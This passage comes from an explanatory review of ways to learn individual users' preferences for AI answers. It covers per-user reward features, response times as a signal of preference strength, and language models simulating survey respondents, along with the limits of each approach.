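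All these methods also assume that behaviour reflects welfare. Nam and colleagues point out that a user may be frustrated by a correct answer or satisfied with one that is subtly wrong. Someone who reads every word of an answer about warning signs may find it useful, or may be frightened. Chang and colleagues also warn that their results could encourage companies to track people's mouse and eye movements without consent.

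### A few comparisons from each user

If people disagree, a company could learn what each user prefers instead of choosing one answer for everyone. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, propose a way to do this with very few comparisons. They assume that person h's utility from answer y is a weighted sum of features:

u_h(y) = w_h1·φ₁(y) + w_h2·φ₂(y) + … + w_hd·φ_d(y)

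The features φ might correspond to caution or length, but nobody has to name them. A language model learns them from the raters' comparisons, using a record of which rater made each choice. For a new person, the system keeps the features fixed and estimates only that person's weights w.

The first test of the method used simulated people who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text. After ten comparisons from a new person, the method predicted about 70 per cent of that person's other choices, and thirty comparisons were enough for it to adapt well. In a second test, existing reward models took the place of people, and the method matched or beat a standard reward model in most cases. Because the people in the first test were simulated and the reward models in the second reflect averages over many people's preferences, neither test shows how well the method would work for an individual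 patient.

Barreto and colleagues also prove a limit on how far performance on the training data can differ from performance across the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, this limit doesn't shrink to zero however many comparisons each rater makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, it is smallest when every comparison comes from a different person. This result is about predicting choices; measuring strong preferences still requires repeated answers from the same person, as found earlier. They assume that raters are a random sample of the population, which volunteers usually aren't.

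The method works for a silent user only if that user agrees to make some comparisons and the model has learned the relevant features from the raters' choices. If distance from a hospital never affected those choices, for example, the model may have no feature for it, and no set of weights can make up for that.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, suggest also recording how long each choice takes. In a standard model of decision-making, people choose faster when they have a stronger preference. If z is 1 when a person chooses *a* and −1 when they choose *b*, and t is the time taken in the model's units, the utility gap is

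*d* = (average of z) / (2 × average of t)

Response times could help distinguish people with gaps of 4 and 8, whose choices alone look nearly the same. Under this model, the person with a gap of 8 decides in about half the time. The average response times have to come from one person's repeated choices or from people with the same preferences, because the formula doesn't give the average gap of a mixed group.

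Response times may make it easier to learn unseen people's preferences from their choices. In data from 42 people choosing between foods, adding response times raised accuracy for unseen people from 63 to 71 per cent after 16 examples. They would be harder to measure reliably for long chatbot answers, because people spend much of the time reading. Under the Bradley–Terry model, choices alone do contain the necessary information, since ordinary logistic regression could recover a person's weights from enough varied comparisons. Sun and colleagues argue that adapting to unseen people from choices alone is fundamentally impossible, but their proof covers only a simplified transformer that applies one fixed linear formula to everyone's comparisons.

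### Simulated users

A company could have a language model simulate silent users instead of asking them. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, tested how closely such simulations match real people. They gave two language models descriptions of 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each description covered 31 traits, including age, health, income and personal values. The models answered 15 questions on topics such as trust, immigration and climate change, and the researchers compared the answers with those the participants had given.

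The traits predicted 19 per cent of the variation in real people's answers. Measured on the same scale, the variation they predicted in the simulated answers was 62 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47 per cent for GPT-5-mini. The simulated answers were close to what was typical for someone with those traits, but their correlation with the actual person's answers was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Asking GPT-5-mini the same question repeatedly added only 12 per cent as much variation as real people showed beyond what their traits predicted.

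In the earlier example of experts and novices, suppose a model gives every simulated person the most common answer in their group. All the experts, who are 30 per cent of users, then choose *a*, and all the novices choose *b*. Simulated support for *a* is therefore 30 per cent, whereas reweighting the real answers gave 52 per cent. The models in the study weren't this extreme, but they also tied answers too closely to traits.

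Both were small models from 2025, and better ones may imitate people more accurately. But even a perfect imitation of survey participants would leave the main question open, because survey participants are people who agreed to answer. To estimate q₀ from simulated participants, the company has to assume both that selection is ignorable and that the language model imitates the participants correctly. Without those assumptions, adding simulated users doesn't narrow the bounds.

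Suchecki and Florès think simulated respondents can still help test questionnaires and compare broad groups. A company could use them to find confusing questions before it contacts real silent users, whose patience is limited.
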